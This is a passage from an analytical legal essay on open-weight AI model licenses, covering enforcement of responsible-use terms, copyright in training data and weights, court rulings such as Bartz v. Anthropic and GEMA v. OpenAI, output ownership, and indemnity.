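Meeker's second objection was that license terms stay fixed as ethics change. One of her examples was a "No Tech for ICE" license, aimed at the US immigration agency, which she thought showed how quickly political controversies pass. The problem is real, but she overstates how fixed the terms are. The RAIL Initiative tells users who have fixed a model's limitations to ask the developer for a separate license. Later RAIL licenses have also dropped some terms, including a duty to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of a model. A lab that trained its model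 alone can relax its terms at any time. Relaxing them is much harder when several companies have modified a model in turn, because a user may need permission from each of them.

Her third objection was that ethical licensors may have only copyright remedies and that these are "only economic". The second claim is wrong under US law, because courts can also order an infringer to stop. Earlier in the same slides, Meeker warned that "injunctive relief" in the Vizio case could make companies more cautious about open source. Mitchell thought a violator might have little to give beyond a promise to stop, backed by a judge's order.

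Courts do not grant such orders automatically. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a plaintiff has had to show, among other things, harm that money cannot repair. Even after the appeals court ruled for the programmer in *Jacobsen*, the trial judge refused a preliminary injunction because the programmer had not shown enough evidence of such harm. A lab trying to stop a medical service would also have to explain how the service harms the lab, since the people at risk are the patients.

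Meeker's objection is stronger if it means that copyright protects the wrong interests. Copyright damages are based on the owner's losses and the infringer's profits. A patient who receives bad advice from Ana's service cannot collect them and, under most licenses, cannot sue to enforce the restriction. A license could give victims an express right to enforce its terms, as Mitchell suggested, but that right would rest on contract and could not be used against Ben.

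The RAIL Initiative takes a more modest view of enforcement, though it was not replying to Meeker. It describes a license as the developer's statement of how people should use the model. It says a developer who finds a violation should first contact the user, who may have made a mistake. If that fails, the developer can ask the site hosting the offending model to take it down. The group regards a lawsuit as the exception.

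This approach suits models that people republish in public. A hosting site can remove the mirror that Ben used without deciding who owns the weights, provided its own rules allow that. The approach does little about Ana, who runs the model on her own computers, where the lab may never discover her use. As far as Henderson and Lemley knew in 2025, no developer had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms, despite clear evidence of misuse. They suggest this is partly because many developers train on material scraped from websites whose terms forbid it, so they have little to gain from persuading judges to enforce such terms strictly.

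## How a weight license relates to training data and outputs

A license on weights grants only the rights the licensor holds. Meeker's 2023 definition did not address whether rights to the training data had been cleared, so a model could fully meet it and still expose users to claims from people who hold those rights.

### Meeker's argument about training

In her April 2023 slides, Meeker gave reasons why training a model might require little copyright clearance. She argued that a model is a set of probabilities, not a "collage" of its training data, and that short phrases and stock elements are free to use. She concluded that training probably does not redistribute the data to users, copy protectable material, or produce a derivative work (an adaptation such as a translation or a film version). If it does any of these, she thought it is probably fair use, the US defense that permits some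 copying without permission. She added that the question was unsettled.

Meeker's claim about copying does not hold for training. A developer has to collect and store whole works before a program can learn from them. Even the US Department of Justice, in a court filing supporting OpenAI's position on training (*Statement of Interest of the United States*, 2026), accepts that training involves copying entire works at an early step. The developer therefore needs permission or a defense for those copies, whatever the weights contain.

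The point about short phrases applies to the finished model, and it fails when a model has memorized a text. Suppose a model gives each correct next word of a 50-word passage a probability of 90 percent. It will reproduce the whole passage about once in 200 attempts (0.9 multiplied by itself 50 times is roughly 0.005). At 99 percent per word, it will succeed about 60 percent of the time. Together, these probabilities can preserve an author's choice and order of words, which copyright protects, even though no single probability is worth protecting.

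Her view of derivative works has held up better. In November 2023, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed as nonsensical the theory that Meta's LLaMA models were themselves adaptations of the books in their training data. Most works affect the weights only slightly, and nobody could recognize them there.

### Whether weights contain copies

Models memorize some works far more than others. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that the largest models they tested had not memorized most books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a model anyone can download, had memorized almost all of a few books, including the first Harry Potter novel.

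In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case about nine German songs. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had shown that ChatGPT returned the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics, even though the lyrics existed there only as probability values. It also held that the German exception for text and data mining covers copies made to analyze works but not memorization. The first holding contradicts Meeker's inference from "probabilities" to "no copying", although she was discussing US law.

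A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled the other way in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Stability AI had published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty, a photo agency, dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that the weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The judge disagreed because the weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs.

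The two rulings differ partly because the courts had different evidence. The Munich court had seen lyrics reproduced nearly word for word, while the London judge accepted that the weights stored no photographs. The same file could easily contain a copy of a famous lyric and no trace of an obscure photograph, so courts may have to decide work by work whether the weights contain a copy. OpenAI could appeal the Munich decision, as Getty did the London one.

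American courts have not settled whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In August 2024 a federal judge in California let a group of artists pursue the theory that Stable Diffusion contains copies of their pictures.

### Fair use

US courts weigh four factors when deciding whether a use is fair: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the original. A use that serves a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative, is more likely to be fair.

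In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup held that training the Claude models on books was fair use and called it "transformative—spectacularly so". But he held that downloading millions of pirated books to build a permanent library was not fair use. Wolters Kluwer's *Does Using In-Copyright Works as Training Data Infringe?* quotes his view that piracy of books available elsewhere is "inherently, irredeemably infringing". Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026 and calls the sum a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. That is misleading, because Anthropic had already won on training and was paying for the pirated copies.

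Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025). He also found training highly transformative and ruled for Meta, but mainly because the authors who sued offered little evidence of harm to their market. He thought a model could flood the market with competing books, even if none of them copied a sentence, and that developers would therefore often need to pay. He was less concerned about piracy than Alsup and thought it did not "move the needle".

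The Justice Department filed its statement on September 1, 2026, in the *New York Times* case against OpenAI and related suits. It called Chhabria's theory of market harm "deeply flawed" because copyright protects an author's expression from competition, but not the author's genre. The department noted that Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked, and argued that on Chhabria's logic she would have owed Hemingway damages for every piece she published. It wants courts to judge training separately from outputs, since training "does not reveal anything to the public at all".

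The law professor Matthew Sag largely agrees. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026), he notes that the judge is free to ignore the filing.

The department's argument fits an online service better than an open-weight release. OpenAI keeps its main models on its own servers and can block an output that repeats an article. A lab that publishes weights also releases whatever they contain, and users can run them without a filter. Alsup's ruling has a similar limit because, although he assumed Claude had memorized some of the books, he relied on the software Anthropic had placed between the model and its users to stop infringing outputs.

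Meeker supported the defendant in the first of these disputes to reach a federal appeals court. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, had built a legal search engine using material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. The ABA Journal reported that in February 2025 a judge held that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. That September, Meeker filed a *Brief of Heather Meeker as Amicus Curiae in Support of Defendant-Appellant* (2025). *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) reports that the Third Circuit upheld the ruling and rejected the fair use defense on September 29, 2026.

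Madigan writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, and the title may be overstated. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court made a point of saying that this was not a generative AI case. ROSS was also building a direct rival to the service it had copied from. Still, ROSS lost even though it had told the court that its search engine "produced only non-infringing outputs", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, so non-infringing outputs are not always a sufficient defense.

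Meeker's view that training is "probably fair use" is still a reasonable prediction for a general model trained on lawfully acquired works. It is much less reliable for a model trained on pirated copies, or for a product that competes with the works it was trained on. According to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), US courts had still not settled the question as of November 5, 2026.

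### What a finding of copies would mean for users

*Talkin Bout AI Generation* (2025) points out that models offered as online services raise different legal issues from models released for download. Users of a hosted model receive only its outputs, while people who download the weights receive everything in them.

Suppose a US court finds that the model in the earlier example contains a song lyric. Ana and Ben both copied the lyric when they downloaded the weights, Ana from the lab and Ben from the mirror site. Whoever uploaded the file to the mirror distributed the lyric. Under US law, a person can infringe copyright without knowing it, so Ana's good faith would help her mostly with damages. The lab's license would not help her, because the lab had no rights in the lyric to license.

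Each of them would need a separate fair use defense. Ana's looks fairly good because she interprets blood tests and has no interest in the song. The uploader has a harder case because the upload made the whole file available to everyone, though it would help that hardly anyone downloads a language model to read one lyric. If the defense failed, the songwriter could seek statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work registered in time, without proving any loss. The songwriter could also ask for an order to destroy the infringing copies. The lab could train a new version without the lyric, but it could not recall the old file.

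British law is more lenient toward people in Ana's position. A business that merely possesses or distributes an infringing copy is liable only if it knew or had reason to believe that the copy was infringing. After a widely reported judgment against a model, a business would find it much harder to claim that it didn't know.

For now the risk to an ordinary business is small, because the major lawsuits have been against developers, who made the first copies and have more money. A takedown notice to the site hosting the weights is a more likely problem, and could leave users without updates.

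### Open source code as training data

Meeker also warned in her slides that training data is subject to "a minefield of licenses, and lack of licenses". For example, many public projects on GitHub allow copying only if the author's name and the license text stay with the code. Others have no license, so their authors reserve all rights.

In November 2022, programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, a coding assistant trained on open source projects. The complaint in *Doe v. GitHub* claimed that the companies had broken the open source licenses and removed copyright notices in violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It did not allege copyright infringement, as Authors Alliance's *Github Copilot Class Action Lawsuit* (2022) explains. The claims reflect that many open source authors want credit rather than payment. Meeker thought it unclear how a developer could fix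 or avoid the problem. Copyright Society's *The Role of Attribution Rights in Open Source and Creative Commons License* (2023), the program for a panel she joined that October, described attribution in machine learning as "difficult if not impossible to provide".

*Copyright Claim Fails in GitHub Case* reports that the judge dismissed claims of "copyright infringement" and unfair profit. The claims it calls copyright infringement were about removed notices, and the judge rejected them in 2024 because the programmers had not shown that Copilot reproduced their code identically. The judge let the programmers appeal that question to the Ninth Circuit, and their claim for breach of the open source licenses survived.

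The case bears on whether copyleft code in the training data could force a developer to release the weights under the same license. If training is fair use, the developer needs no permission, so the license's conditions do not apply under copyright law. If the weights contain no recognizable part of the code, they are not a modified version of it either. The programmer who wrote the code would then have to rely on contract, which raises the same problems of assent and preemption as model licenses.

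Contract can still matter a great deal to the developer. University of Minnesota Libraries' *Copyright and generative AI* notes that subscription terms can bar the use of journals as training data even while the copyright question is open. But Ana and Ben never accepted those terms, so a contract claim could normally be brought only against the developer, while a copyright claim could also be brought against people who later receive the file.

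### Uncertainty and the size of companies

Meeker expected the legal uncertainty to hurt small companies most. She wrote in the slides that defendants with "large war chests" would defend themselves vigorously, while smaller ones "may suffer in the meantime". Her topic for the October panel was how legal ambiguity "will result in industry consolidation".

ROSS is a good example of the harm she described. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020, and ROSS closed in early 2021, blaming the lawsuit. The appeals court ruled more than five years later. Anthropic, by contrast, was able to agree to pay $1.5 billion and stay in business.

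The Justice Department made a related argument but blamed licensing fees. It warned that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford them, which would leave those companies with an oligopoly. If that is right, a clear ruling that developers must pay would remove the ambiguity Meeker describes without stopping consolidation, and only a clear ruling for developers would address both concerns. Open weights soften the effect somewhat, because a small company can adapt a published model instead of training one, but it then depends on the large developers that are still willing to publish.

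### Who owns the outputs

Often nobody owns the copyright in a model's output. The human authorship rule that makes copyright in weights doubtful also applies to outputs, so a blood-test summary that Ana's service generates from a short prompt probably has no copyright. If Ana rewrites the summary, she owns the parts she created. The lab has an even weaker claim than Ana, since it supplied neither the prompt nor the edits. Terms that give users "ownership" of outputs can transfer only the rights the provider has, and it may have none.

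An output can also repeat someone else's protected text, and a weight license cannot change that person's rights. The Justice Department accepts that such outputs raise separate questions.

Some developers forbid people to train competing models on their models' outputs. If the outputs have no copyright, training on them is not copyright infringement. A copyright in the weights would not help the developer much, because a rival that trains on a model's answers copies its behavior rather than its weights. The developer could still bring a contract claim against people who accepted the terms. But copyright law is more likely to preempt that claim than one enforcing a ban on medical advice, because the training ban restricts the copying of uncopyrighted material and protects the developer's business rather than the public.

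Meta's license for Llama 4 allows users to train other models on Llama's outputs, but if they distribute such a model, its name must begin with "Llama". The licenses for Llama 2 and the first Llama 3 models prohibited using outputs to improve other large language models. OpenMDW, the Linux Foundation's license, places no restrictions or obligations on outputs.

Suppose Ana publishes thousands of answers from Llama 4 on her website, and Ben, who has never accepted Meta's license, trains a model on them. If Ana distributed a model trained on the same answers, she would have to follow the naming rule, but Ben could probably give his model any name. Under OpenMDW, both could choose any name.

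### What a company gets from an open-weight release

The main benefit of running a model on one's own computers is control. Meeker told Stanford Law School that some people would reject any model that runs on someone else's computers, however good it is, because they do not want to hand over their information. For the same reason, she considers a Chinese model on a company's own machines less risky than a service run from China. She added that AI products now connect models to many other tools, and she did not know whether a company could control all of those connections.

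The company usually gives up indemnity, a promise to cover the cost of other people's legal claims. OpenAI, Microsoft and other large providers indemnify business customers against copyright claims over outputs, with conditions such as leaving the safety filters on. Open-weight licenses normally disclaim all warranties instead. Meta's license for Llama 4 even requires users to indemnify Meta against claims that arise from their use or distribution of the model. IBM is one exception. It publishes its Granite models under an open source license and indemnifies customers who use them through its paid platform, though not people who simply download the files.

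Without an indemnity, the company has to check the rights itself. It should read the licenses of the model it downloads and of any earlier model that the developer modified, since a fine-tuner cannot remove the original developer's terms. Models built on other models are common, and according to the Open Source Initiative, about 2.5 percent of all models on Hugging Face build on Alibaba's Qwen family alone. The company should also check what the developer has disclosed about the training data, especially whether any of it came from pirate sites, and test whether the model repeats long passages. For many models, the developer has disclosed too little to establish where the data came from, and the company has to decide whether it can bear the risk.
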